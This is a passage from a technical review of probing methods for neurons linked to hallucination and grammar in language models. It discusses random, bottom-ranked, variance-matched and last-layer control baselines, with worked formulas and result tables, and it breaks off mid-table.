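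The clearest examples of activity matching come from ablation studies, which switch units off and measure the effect. Several of these studies ablate features from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that represents a layer's activity as a long list of mostly inactive features. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) switched off 26 features linked to self-correction in Llama-3.3-70B, which reduced self-correction. Switching off three random sets, matched on how often and how strongly the features were active, produced no such reduction.

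*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) matched its control features on magnitude and then checked the result at each level of activity. Removing features tied to a single token did more damage than removing the controls, even in the least active quarter. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the largest possible difference), the effect size was 0.27 to 0.43 in that quarter and 0.69 to 0.83 in the most active one. Differences in activity therefore cannot explain the whole result, but the size of the effect depends heavily on them.

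Matching a random set to the target set on one property can make the two differ on another. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random features until their combined output is about as large as that of the target features, so the random set may contain more or fewer features than the target set. This is reasonable in an ablation study, where the concern is how much activity the researchers remove. A probing study has to keep the number of neurons, $k$, fixed because each extra neuron gives the probe another weight to fit.

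The right way to match the control neurons thus depends on which alternative explanation the study needs to rule out. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), which looked for neurons whose removal makes a model collapse, used separate controls for different explanations. One removed random neurons from each type of component, to test whether location explained the collapse. Another removed the neurons with the largest parameters, to test whether parameter size explained it.

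### When matching goes too far

A stricter match is not always better, because it can remove the effect under study. Variance matching does this to a small degree. If a neuron's average activity differs by $\Delta$ between true and false answers, its variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_w^2 + \pi(1-\pi)\Delta^2$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance within each class and $\pi$ is the base rate. The second term is part of the signal that the selection method is looking for. For the best single neurons in *Readable but Not Controllable*, $\Delta/\sigma_w$ ranges from 0.92 in Llama to 1.28 in Meditron. With those models' base rates, the label accounts for 12% of the neuron's variance in Llama and 29% in Meditron. For most neurons the share would be much smaller. Researchers can avoid the problem by matching on the variance within each class.

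Cavus and colleagues propose, but did not run, a control that goes much further by drawing from neurons highly correlated with the selected ones. In their Gemma experiments, 19 of 22 selected neurons had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron, so the two share about half their variance or more. A probe on such substitutes might do as well as the original even if the signal were absent from the other 99% of the network. A tie would then show that the selected neurons are replaceable, but not that selection was useless. The control is valuable for testing claims that the selected neurons are unique, but unsuitable as the only random baseline.

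### NeuroActiSep as a worked case

In a study of hallucination before the model has written anything, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, ranked neurons by their activity at the last token of the prompt. They used three instruction-tuned models: Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each neuron, they took the activation $z_j$ and subtracted the gate value $g_j$, which is the neuron's coordinate of $W_{\text{gate}}x$ before the activation function. The ranking score multiplies the difference between the class averages by the length of the neuron's output vector $w_j$:

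$$\delta_j = z_j - g_j, \qquad Q_j = \left|\,\overline{\delta}_j^{\text{ false}} - \overline{\delta}_j^{\text{ true}}\,\right|\,\lVert w_j\rVert_2$$

The probe receives the signed value of $\delta_j\lVert w_j\rVert_2$. Of the three versions of the subtraction they tried, this one gave selected neurons the best AUROC in two of the three models.

The score favours neurons whose activations vary widely, because it does not divide by the neuron's standard deviation. Suppose two neurons have output vectors of equal length. The first has class averages 0.5 apart and a standard deviation of 5, while the second has averages 0.1 apart and a standard deviation of 0.1. The first gets five times the score, although the second separates the classes far better.

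The selection data came from CounterFact, a collection of facts grouped by type of relation, such as a person's native language. For each model, Derogar Odolou and colleagues built 4,000 pairs of one true and one false answer. The two answers were about different facts but came from the same type of relation, so each type had as many true answers as false ones. They also kept paraphrases of the same fact from appearing in both training and test data.

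They divided the pairs into three folds. Each time, they ranked neurons and trained the probe on two folds, then tested it on the third. They selected as many neurons as the model's residual stream has dimensions, which is 4,096 for Mistral and Llama and 3,584 for Qwen, or just under 1% of the neurons. The table shows the average AUROC for the selected neurons and for three controls of the same size.

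| Neurons given to the probe | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected (highest scores) | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Bottom-ranked (lowest scores) | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| High variance but low score | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Uniform random, mean of 50 draws | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |

The selected neurons beat the bottom-ranked ones by 0.22 to 0.32 but lose to the average random set by 0.004 to 0.015, so at this budget the ranking adds no benefit beyond the number of neurons. The random sets did this well despite two disadvantages. Derogar Odolou and colleagues chose the version of the subtraction based on how well it worked for selected neurons, on the same data. They also found little predictive information in the lower layers, where a uniform draw gets many of its neurons, while most of the selected neurons came from the upper layers.

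The selected set's small deficit may come from how the probes were regularised, so it doesn't show that random neurons are better. The linear probes used an L2 penalty on unscaled features, which constrains neurons with widely varying activations less than others. With about 5,300 training examples and up to 4,096 weights, this could cause more overfitting in the selected set. Standardising the features would show whether this overfitting explains the deficit.

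A second experiment compared the selected neurons with layer-matched random sets on two other question datasets, using 4 to 256 neurons. Selection helped most when the fewest neurons were used, especially on TriviaQA.

### Why bottom-ranked neurons cannot replace a random set

A probe on the bottom-ranked neurons should fail if the ranking works at all, because those neurons score worst on the labels. Comparing the top-ranked neurons with them can show that the ranking isn't reversed, but not that the top-ranked neurons are better than an ordinary set of neurons from the network.

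If 90% of a network's neurons carried the same amount of information about hallucination and 10% carried none, a ranking that put the uninformative 10% last and ordered the rest at random would produce a large gap between top and bottom. But the top-ranked neurons would have almost no advantage over a random set, most of which would also be informative.

The early studies of grammar neurons show how different the two gaps can be. For labelling word meanings with XLNet, another language model, Durrani and colleagues report an accuracy of 90.7% with the top fifth of neurons, 72.1% with a random fifth and 25.4% with the bottom fifth. The top neurons lead the bottom ones by 65 points but the random ones by only 19. Moreover, they had set the probe's penalties partly by searching for a large gap between top and bottom, so its size reflects a tuning choice as well as the network. (Nor did they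 retrain the probe on each set.)

Testing the bottom-ranked neurons as well as the top and random ones is useful when a study trains a separate probe on each set, as *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) did with the language model RoBERTa. Antverg and Belinkov found that, with the same kind of probe, random rankings usually scored between a ranking and its reverse. In the table above, the random sets score higher than both the top and bottom sets, which a comparison of only the top and bottom sets would not have shown.

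Bottom-ranked sets may fail simply because their neurons hardly vary, so Derogar Odolou and colleagues built a high-variance control from neurons that were in both the upper half by variance and the lower half by ranking score. Mistral's AUROC rose from 0.507 with the bottom set to 0.600 with this control, so low variance probably explains part of the bottom set's failure. But the control still excludes every neuron in the upper half of the ranking, so its low score is also partly a result of how its neurons were selected.

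A variance-matched random set would contain neurons whose activations vary as much as those of the selected neurons, but would be drawn without regard to ranking score. Without that comparison, the selected neurons' advantage when few neurons are used could come partly from their higher variance, because the ranking score favors high-variance neurons and matching by layer doesn't equalize variance.

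## Why do random neurons often match selected ones?

How well a group of neurons predicts a label depends on how accurate each neuron is and how much their signals overlap. The neurons that best separate true from false answers often respond to the same thing and so make the same errors, which means that adding a second one helps little. Weaker neurons that make different errors can predict better together. This is one way NeuroActiSep's random sets of several thousand neurons could slightly outscore its top-ranked ones.

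### How much each extra neuron adds

Suppose a probe receives $k$ neurons that separate the two classes equally well. Each neuron's separation, $d$, is its average activation on false answers minus its average on true answers, divided by its standard deviation within a class. If a neuron's average is lower on false answers, we reverse the neuron's sign so that $d$ is positive for all of them.

Suppose also that every pair of neurons has the same correlation, $r$, within each class (the true answers or the false answers). The label is constant within a class, so $r$ measures how strongly the two neurons' errors are correlated.

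The neurons are interchangeable, so the best linear probe weights them equally and adds up their standardised activations. The average of this sum differs by $kd$ between the classes. Its variance within a class is $k$, one unit for each neuron, plus $r$ for each of the $k(k-1)$ ordered pairs. The squared separation of the probe's scores is therefore

$$D^2 = \frac{(kd)^2}{k + k(k-1)r} = \frac{k\,d^2}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

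If the scores are normally distributed with the same variance in both classes, the gap between a random false answer's score and a random true answer's score has mean $D$ and variance 2. AUROC is the probability that this gap is positive:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

$D^2$ grows in proportion to $k$ when the neurons are uncorrelated and stays at $d^2$ when they are perfectly correlated. At a correlation $r$ between these extremes, $k$ neurons give the same $D^2$ as $k/(1+(k-1)r)$ uncorrelated ones, a number that never exceeds $1/r$. That limit is two at $r = 0.5$, even for a probe with a million neurons, and fifty at $r = 0.02$.

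### A worked example

Suppose the selected neurons are strong but redundant ($d = 0.5$, $r = 0.5$), and the random ones are weak but varied ($d = 0.2$, $r = 0.02$). These illustrative values do not come from any model. The table shows the AUROC the formula gives at each budget.

| Neurons, $k$ | Selected ($d=0.5$, $r=0.5$) | Random ($d=0.2$, $r=0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
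| 15 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 300 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| no limit | 0.69 | 0.84 |

A single selected neuron is clearly better than a single random one. At 15 neurons the two sets tie, with $D^2 = 0.469$ for both, and by then adding more selected neurons barely helps. At 300 neurons the random set is much better, even though each random neuron is still much worse than any selected one.

The calculation assumes that activations are normally distributed within each class, with the same correlations in both classes, that all neurons in a set have the same $d$ and $r$, and that the probe has enough training data to find the best weights. None of these assumptions holds exactly for real neurons.

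Correlation can even help a probe when neurons differ in separation. Suppose one neuron has separation $d$, a second has none, and their errors have correlation $r$. The best probe then reaches $D^2 = d^2/(1-r^2)$, because it can use the second neuron to subtract part of the first one's error. With $d = 0.5$ and $r = 0.5$, $D^2$ rises from 0.25 to 0.33. A ranking that scores neurons one at a time would put the second neuron last, but a random draw could include it.

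### Why the two curves may meet instead of crossing

In the example, the random set overtakes the selected one because the selected neurons share an error that the random ones mostly lack. Another simple case leads to a tie at large budgets. Suppose every neuron is a noisy copy of one internal signal $s$, which has separation $D_s$ and a standard deviation of 1 within each class:

$$x_j = \lambda s + \sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\;\varepsilon_j$$

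Here $\varepsilon_j$ is noise unique to neuron $j$, and $\lambda$ measures how closely the neuron follows the signal. Then $d = \lambda D_s$ and $r = \lambda^2$, so the limit of $D^2$ for large $k$ is $d^2/r = D_s^2$, which does not depend on $\lambda$. Strong and weak neurons therefore approach the same limit, though strong ones approach it faster.

A probe needs $9(1-r)/r$ neurons to reach 90% of the ceiling in $D^2$, which is 9 neurons at $r = 0.5$ and about 290 at $r = 0.03$. Selection then lets a probe use many fewer neurons, but it doesn't raise the best score the probe can reach.

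Whether the curves cross or meet therefore depends on whether the selected and random sets share the same errors. In both cases, selection should help most at small budgets.

### The budget sweep on medical questions

*Readable but Not Controllable* measured both curves for three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe used one layer's activity at the end of the prompt to predict whether each of a model's roughly 21,000 medical answers would be a hallucination. The paper's "raw" measure of a neuron's activity is $\phi(W_{\text{gate}}x)$, which omits the factor $W_{\text{up}}x$. A CETT version that includes this factor made little difference to the scores.

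The researchers ranked neurons by their individual AUROC, counting 0.3 as equivalent to 0.7 because a neuron that is reliably lower on hallucinations is just as useful. They then trained probes on the top $k$ neurons and on random sets of $k$ neurons from the same layer, for several values of $k$. They scored the probes by five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set.

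The selected sets outperformed random ones mainly below about 50 neurons. By about 300 neurons the two curves had converged, and both peaked between 300 and 750 before declining. The next table compares the paper's summary scores. Its last column gives the scores for a probe whose L1 penalty selected the neurons.

| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Full layer (neurons) | L1 probe (neurons kept) |
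|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 (14,336) | 0.804 (3,806) |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 (11,008) | 0.800 (1,619) |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 (11,008) | 0.766 (1,767) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 (14,336) | 0.854 (3,046) |

The paper doesn't state the neuron budget used for the "selected" column. Its appendix describes the random set as the same size, which implies 500 neurons, but also labels the selected score the "best" AUROC. If that score is the highest from several budgets, while the random score comes from one fixed budget, then part of the selected neurons' already small lead of 0.002 to 0.007 comes from choosing the maximum.

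The L1 probe's neuron count is a poor estimate of how many neurons are needed for detection, although the paper uses it that way. BioMistral's probe kept 3,806 neurons but scored slightly below a probe using 500 random ones. The count depends on the strength of the penalty, and a weak penalty leaves many neurons with small weights that hardly affect the score.

### Why fewer neurons can beat the whole layer

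In all four models, probes on 500 random neurons scored 0.007 to 0.044 higher than probes on the full layer that contains them. This cannot happen under the formula above, where $D^2$ never falls as $k$ grows. It also cannot happen with any other ideal probe, because the probe could always give the extra neurons zero weight.

The most likely cause of the decline at large budgets is overfitting. With five folds, BioMistral's full-layer probe has to learn 14,336 weights from about 16,800 training answers, so it can fit chance patterns in the training data that don't recur in the test data. A probe on 500 neurons has far fewer weights with which to fit them. A stronger regularization penalty might restore the full layer's score. If it did, the decline would reflect how the researchers trained the probe rather than where the model stores information.

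The full-layer score is therefore not an upper limit on what the layer contains. A random set of moderate size can beat it, so beating it with a small selected set doesn't show that selection found anything special.

### What the medical neurons may have in common

The medical results resemble the case of one shared signal, since the curves converge and selected sets never score much lower than random ones. The paper has some direct evidence for such a signal. One detector's only input was each answer's position along the first principal component, the direction along which activity varies most. Its AUROC was 0.763 to 0.791, compared with 0.767 to 0.863 for the selected neurons.

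But the signal might largely reflect which dataset a question came from. The grouped predictor described earlier, which uses only the dataset, has an AUROC of 0.77 for Meditron and 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA, and the single direction scores 0.774 and 0.763. The match could be a coincidence, but exam questions and PubMed questions differ in wording and format, and many neurons would respond to such a difference. If the signal is mainly the dataset, random sets would catch up quickly because the dataset is easy to recognise. Repeating the sweep within one dataset would show how much of the convergence remains.

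This explanation is weaker for Llama, whose probe clearly beats the grouped predictor. Llama's 500 random neurons still come within 0.004 of the selected ones, so dataset recognition is unlikely to be the whole reason random neurons do well.

Real activations can also differ greatly from those in the worked example. The paper reports a separation of $d = 1.28$ for Meditron's best neuron. If its activity were normally distributed within each class, that neuron alone would have an AUROC of 0.82, higher than any Meditron probe in the table. If the paper measured the separation and the probes' AUROCs on the same answers, the neuron's activity must be far from normal within each class, as it would be if it depended strongly on the dataset. The formula is therefore useful for understanding the shape of the curves, but not for predicting their exact height.

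### Layer-matched sets on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA

Derogar Odolou and colleagues tested small numbers of neurons with a stricter control and without pooling datasets. They ranked neurons using only CounterFact, took the top 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256, and trained new probes on them for TriviaQA and for TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The labels of these two target datasets therefore did not affect which neurons they used.

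For each budget they compared the selected set with 250 layer-matched random sets.

| Model | TriviaQA: selected set beats the random average | TruthfulQA: selected set beats the random average |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | at all seven budgets | up to 64 neurons |
| Qwen2.5-7B | at all seven budgets | at no budget |
| Llama-3-8B | at all seven budgets | up to 128 neurons, by a small margin |

On TriviaQA, the lead of selected neurons over random ones was largest with the fewest neurons and shrank as more were added, as expected if neurons carry redundant information. Some lead remained at 256 neurons, so the thresholds of 50 and 300 from the medical study don't apply generally. They depend on the question, the ranking method and the pool of neurons.

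Qwen's selected neurons gained nothing on TruthfulQA and mostly stayed within one standard deviation of the random average. A plausible reason is that the ranking did not transfer. CounterFact and TriviaQA both test whether a model can recall a fact, whereas TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats a popular falsehood. A neuron that is strong on recall may be ordinary on TruthfulQA, which would make the selected set little different from a random one. Redundancy alone doesn't explain the result, because at four neurons it has little room to cancel a real advantage.

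TruthfulQA is also a less precise test. After removing refusals and unlabelled answers, Derogar Odolou and colleagues had about 800 answers per model, compared with more than 9,600 test answers per model for TriviaQA. The AUROC of their main linear probe on TruthfulQA had a standard deviation of 0.014 to 0.033 across folds, which is large enough to hide a small gain.

Their experiments on depth also suggest that highly ranked neurons overlap. The ranking favoured the upper layers, but when they ranked neurons only up to a given layer, the score on CounterFact stopped improving well before the last layers. Halfway up the network, selecting the best 1% of each layer did about as well as selecting twice as many neurons globally. On the two target datasets, the best result in five of six cases came from ranking only the first half or three-quarters of the layers, so the many top-ranked neurons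 above that point added little. None of these experiments measures correlation directly, so the overlap is only inferred from the scores.

### The same pattern for grammar

The pattern also appears outside hallucination research. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell ordinary sentences from versions damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then tested the probes on BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones.

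To find a small set, they used an L1-penalised probe on the outputs of all layers together and adjusted the penalty until 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1% or 0.5% of the coordinates remained. The smallest of these sets has about 10 members. They trained a new L2-penalised probe on each selected set and on 30 random sets of the same size. (Their "neurons" are coordinates of each layer's output, not of the hidden layer inside the feed-forward block.)

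Even the random sets predicted grammaticality fairly well, and the selected sets' lead grew as the sets got smaller. Wang and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across most layers but a small subset of neurons carries a disproportionate share of it. The experiment is a useful check on the hallucination studies because the labels come from how the researchers built the sentences. Half of the training examples are damaged, so probes cannot gain from a difference in base rates between data sources.

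### Why a large gain in H-Neurons can also be right

Gao and colleagues found that selected neurons beat random ones by 14 to 20 percentage points on TriviaQA, but their probes used very few neurons. The shares of neurons they report imply about 9 for Llama-3.1-8B and about 160 for Mistral-7B, out of 458,752 in each model. Selected neurons could have a large lead when a probe uses 9 neurons and still only tie with random ones when it uses 300 or 4,000.

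The formula gives a rough estimate of how many random neurons it would take to match the selected ones. On a balanced test set with the best cutoff, accuracy is $\Phi(D/2)$. Llama's TriviaQA accuracies of 70.1% with selected neurons and 56.1% with random ones imply separations of about 1.05 and 0.31, so the squared separation is about 12 times larger for the selected set. If random neurons were uncorrelated, matching it would take at least 12 times as many, or roughly 110. For Mistral the ratio is about 7, which gives roughly 1,100 neurons, still only 0.24% of the network. Correlated random neurons would need more, and might never match the selected set if their separation levelled off too low. Gao and colleagues tested only one number of neurons per model, so their data don't show whether, or at what size, a random set would match the selected one.

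The selection method probably also helps explain why random neurons matched selected ones. The medical study and NeuroActiSep rank neurons one at a time, which can fill the selected set with near-copies, whereas an L1-penalised probe tends to drop them. This redundancy can greatly weaken a small set. Ten neurons that each have $d = 0.5$ reach a combined AUROC of 0.87 if they are uncorrelated, but only 0.68 if their pairwise correlation is 0.5.

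Budget does not fully explain the difference. With 160 neurons, Mistral's selected set still beats the random set by 16.7 points, although the medical curves had nearly converged at that size. The medical study drew its random neurons from the best-scoring layer. If Gao and colleagues drew theirs from the whole network, many would come from layers with little information about the answer. They also read the neurons while the model was writing its answer, when the signal may be organised differently than at the end of the prompt. A sweep on their data that drew random neurons from the same layers as the selected ones would separate the effect of the layers from that of the neurons.

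### Why a study should show the whole curve

Testing only one budget can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neurons, depending on the budget chosen. In the worked example, selection raises AUROC from 0.56 to 0.64 with one neuron but lowers it from 0.82 to 0.69 with 300. Either result alone would be correct but would describe the neurons poorly.

*Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) found a similar dependence in a different kind of experiment. It searched language models for the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that handle a particular programming language's syntax, and compared each set of components with random sets of the same size. In the main comparison, with a limit of 12 components, only one combination of model and language, CodeLlama-7B on Rust, beat the random sets after correction for multiple tests. An earlier version of the paper had based its main negative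 claim on that limit, whose only justification was to keep the search manageable. With a limit of 40, the search returned every candidate component in four cases and a single component in four others. The paper concludes that localisation results depend as much on the search budget as on the model.

A performance curve for selected neurons alone doesn't show that they do better than random ones. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe on a layer's output to predict whether a model would solve a problem. They then gradually removed the inputs with the smallest weights until 1% remained. AUROC hardly fell, and they took this as strong evidence for a sparse set of "value neurons".

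The flat curve shows that the remaining 1% is enough for the prediction, but a random 1% might have been enough too, and Xu and colleagues report no prediction curve for random sets. The possibility is worth testing because question length, which many neurons could plausibly track, had an average AUROC of 0.62 in their results, against 0.67 for the value neurons. A fair test would train a new probe on each random set.

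The most informative plot shows performance against the number of neurons, with one curve for selected neurons and another for random ones, including the spread across random draws. It runs from one neuron to the point where both curves level off, and a logarithmic neuron axis keeps the small sets visible. Readers can then compare the curves horizontally, to see how many neurons each needs for the same performance, as well as vertically. In the worked example, 5 selected neurons do as well as 13 random ones, which describes the reduction in neurons at that level of performance better than the difference in AUROC does. If the random curve never reaches the selected one, even with many neurons and well-tuned probes, the selected neurons carry information that random sets of that size lack.

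## Why is the last layer a strong control, and when does it mislead?

A probe on the last layer can be trained without ranking neurons or comparing layers, so using it as a baseline tests whether the search for neurons improved prediction. But if the selected neurons predict a label better, they may be unusually informative, or the last layer may just be a poor source of information about that label.

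### Four baselines with one name

"Last-layer baseline" can mean at least four different probes. The table shows how many inputs each one has for Llama-3-8B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions.

| Input to the probe | Number of inputs | Hypothesis under test |
|---|---|---|
| $k$ random last-layer neurons | $k$ | Any neurons near the output predict as well as the selected ones |
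| $k$ best last-layer neurons | $k$ | Searching the other layers adds nothing to searching the last one |
| Whole output of the last feed-forward block | 4,096 | The selected neurons predict no better than the last block's update |
| Whole final residual stream | 4,096 | The selected neurons predict no better than the vector from which the model computes its output |

A set selected from the whole network could beat $k$ random last-layer neurons either because selection works or because other layers are better. Comparing the set with the $k$ best last-layer neurons helps to separate these explanations. If researchers choose both sets with the same ranking method and training data, both benefit from selection, and any remaining gain comes from the freedom to use other layers.

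The whole residual stream is not specific to the last layer. Leaving normalisation aside, it ends up as the sum of every layer's updates:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\ell} a_\ell + \sum_j z_j\,w_j$$

Here $x_0$ is the token's starting vector and $a_\ell$ is the attention update of layer $\ell$. The last sum runs over every neuron in every layer, with activation $z_j$ and output vector $w_j$. A linear probe with weights $v$ computes $v\cdot x_{\text{final}}$, which gives neuron $j$ the weight $v\cdot w_j$. In Llama-3-8B, the 4,096 entries of $v$ therefore determine the weights of all 458,752 neurons, whereas a probe on $k$ selected neurons can set each weight separately.

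A selected set of neurons can outperform the final residual stream even when the stream contains the same information, because a linear probe may be unable to separate those neurons' contributions from everything else added to the stream. A tie doesn't show that the last layer computed the label, since the selected neurons may have added the information to the stream several layers earlier. The output of the last feed-forward block is a narrower control because it sums over only the last layer's neurons.

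Researchers should match the number of inputs or at least report it, because extra inputs can raise a baseline's score by adding information or lower it by giving the probe more chance patterns to fit. The latter probably happened in the medical study, where a full layer scored below 500 random neurons. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, report that 200 selected coordinates of a layer's output recover 98.3% of the full probe's AUROC, while 100 random ones reach an AUROC of only 0.840. Some of that gap may be because the selected set has twice as many inputs.

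Derogar Odolou and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. When the selected set is small, researchers can instead shrink the whole vector by projecting it onto $k$ random directions. This need not weaken the baseline much, since *Readable but Not Controllable* reports that low-dimensional random projections kept most of the detection performance.

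### Why it can be hard to beat

At a given position, anything that affects the model's choice of the next token must also affect the final residual stream. A linear probe can often read this information, though that isn't guaranteed. The layer is also fixed in advance, so the score isn't inflated by trying many layers and keeping the best result.

Lee and colleagues gave each model a true or false answer from the dataset and trained a logistic regression on the last layer's output at the last token. This probe had an average AUROC of 0.918 across three models and three datasets. Because the models didn't write these answers, the score doesn't reliably show how well the probe would detect a model's own mistakes. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B, the direction given by the difference between the class averages for supplied answers separated the model's own true and false answers no better than chance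 (AUROC 0.477).

A small number of last-layer neurons can also do well. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) gave Llama-3-8B unfinished sentences and used a classifier to predict whether the next word would be a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They scored neurons with integrated gradients, a method that raises a neuron's value from zero in steps and adds up the effect on the output. For each selected neuron, the classifier received a 1 if the neuron was among the layer's top 5% for that sentence and a 0 otherwise.

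With 97 last-layer neurons, the classifier was 91% accurate. Always guessing "noun" would be about 42% accurate if the test sentences had the same mix of word classes as the whole dataset. However, Saki Norouzi and colleagues computed the attribution scores with a formula that includes the next word's category, which is the label. They did this for the test sentences too, so some of the label may have leaked into the classifier's inputs. They also didn't train a classifier on random last-layer neurons.

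Eight of the nine layers from 21 to 29 scored higher than the last layer, and layer 28 scored highest, at 95%. But all eight classifiers used more neurons than the last layer's classifier, from 146 to 231, and the test set had only about 480 sentences, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about one percentage point. So the last layer may be nearly as good as the others for this task. That would not be surprising, because the word class of the next token is close to what the last layer has to produce.

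Saki Norouzi and colleagues present the 97 neurons as a finding, not as a baseline. A hallucination study could use the same idea as a control by ranking last-layer neurons with its own method and probing the top $k$. Derogar Odolou and colleagues compare selected neurons with whole last-layer vectors but don't report such a probe.

### Ranking methods agree less in the last layer

Different ranking methods pick different sets of the $k$ best last-layer neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compares six methods on BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and XLM-R. All three models have 12 layers, and the neurons are the 768 outputs of each layer.

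For each part of speech, Fan and colleagues took the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons from each method and measured their overlap with a consensus of the other methods. The overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The table shows how the overlap changed from layer 6 to layer 12 for four of the methods. A random ranking had an overlap of about 0.02.

| Ranking method | BERT | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
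|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of an L1-penalised probe | 0.545 → 0.395 | 0.453 → 0.350 | 0.471 → 0.267 |
| Weights of a probe with both L1 and L2 penalties | 0.544 → 0.391 | 0.495 → 0.380 | 0.531 → 0.373 |
| Weights of an L2-penalised probe | 0.405 → 0.360 | 0.491 → 0.510 | 0.446 → 0.455 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.550 → 0.515 | 0.589 → 0.580 | 0.590 → 0.497 |

Agreement fell sharply for the two methods with an L1 penalty and much less for most of the others. Fan and colleagues attribute this to strong correlations among last-layer neurons. The explanation is plausible, because an L1 penalty tends to keep one of several near-identical neurons and drop the rest, but they infer the correlations from the rankings.

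These scores measure how much the methods agree, not how accurate the resulting probes are. Two methods could pick different last-layer neurons that are near-copies of each other and produce equally accurate probes, so the result isn't evidence that the last layer is a weak baseline. It does mean that a study should name the method it used to choose its "best" last-layer neurons and use the same method for its selected set.

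Fan and colleagues also tested prediction, but averaged the results over all of BERT's layers. On balanced yes-or-no questions about parts of speech, probes were 81% accurate with 30 random neurons and 92% accurate with 100. With neurons chosen by the best ranking method, accuracy rose to 95% and 98%. If the last layer is typical, even 30 or 100 random neurons from it would be a strong baseline for grammar.

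### The best layer is often earlier

The main weakness of the last layer as a control is that the label may be easier to read from an earlier layer. When Gurnee and colleagues compared methods of choosing neurons in 2023, they used each feature's highest score across layers, because features tended to appear only in particular layers.

Newer work on text embeddings, the vectors that search and classification systems use to compare texts, finds the same pattern for whole layers. *Layer by Layer* (2025) tested three models and found that some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average. It suggests this is because middle layers have discarded noise but not yet lost too much information to compression. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found intermediate layers that beat the last one in all the Qwen3, Llama 3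 and Gemma 3 models it examined, and proposes probing at 60% of a model's depth.

For hallucination, the best layer varies widely between studies. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and every other model in the table has 32.

| Study | Input to the probe | Best layers |
|---|---|---|
| *Readable but Not Controllable* | Neurons, start of generation | BioMistral 17, Meditron 14, PMC-LLaMA 10, Llama-3.1-8B 15 |
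| Lee and colleagues | Layer output, end of a supplied answer | Llama-3.1-8B 14, Mistral-7B 16, Qwen2.5-7B 18 |
| Derogar Odolou and colleagues | Residual stream, end of the prompt | Mistral-7B 25, Qwen2.5-7B 21, Llama-3-8B 31 |
| Derogar Odolou and colleagues | Feed-forward output, end of the prompt | Mistral-7B 22, Qwen2.5-7B 22, Llama-3-8B 26 |

The best layer can also vary within one study. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, PMC-LLaMA's best layer is 2, 3, 8 or 10, depending on the measure of activity and the token position, yet the AUROC stays between 0.767 and 0.768. Llama's best layer is 15 at the start of generation and 25 or 28 in the prompt. A layer chosen in one study is therefore a poor guide for another, and a small shift in the best layer is weak evidence of where the information is.

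Researchers should report both the last layer and the best single layer. To find the best layer, they train the same probe on every layer and pick the one with the highest validation score, since picking it by test score would inflate the baseline. This takes little compute. Lee and colleagues scored every layer with 5,000 examples in about 30 seconds on one graphics processor.

In their experiments, the average AUROC was 0.918 for the last layer, 0.941 for the middle layer and 0.952 for the best layer. A selected set of neurons with an AUROC of 0.935 would score higher than the last layer but lower than a probe on the middle layer, which also needs no search. The middle layer is a sensible additional baseline when labelled data are too scarce to choose a layer.

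A poorly tuned probe can also make the last layer look worse than it is. When Lee and colleagues repeated the test on instruction-tuned versions of the models, a stronger L2 penalty raised the last-layer probe's score from 0.889 to 0.921 and the best-layer probe's score from 0.935 to 0.957. The last-layer probe's gain of 0.032 was almost as large as the remaining gap of 0.036 between the two layers.

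### Selected neurons against whole representations

Derogar Odolou and colleagues compared their selected neurons with both whole last-layer vectors. The table shows the AUROC of linear probes on CounterFact, the dataset used to rank the neurons. All four inputs are the same size.

| Input to the probe | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final feed-forward output | 0.795 | 0.705 | 0.747 |
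| Final residual stream | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |
| Selected neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons from all layers | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |

The selected neurons beat both last-layer vectors in every model. For Mistral, they score 0.028 higher than the residual stream, but random neurons score 0.032 higher, so selection cannot explain the gain. It may come from access to better layers or from the probe's ability to weight each neuron separately. A probe on random neurons from the last layer alone would help distinguish these explanations.

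They then trained new probes on the selected neurons using TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network with three hidden layers. The next table compares the results at the end of the prompt, with the highest score for each type of probe in bold.

| Probe and input | TriviaQA: Mistral | Qwen | Llama | TruthfulQA: Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
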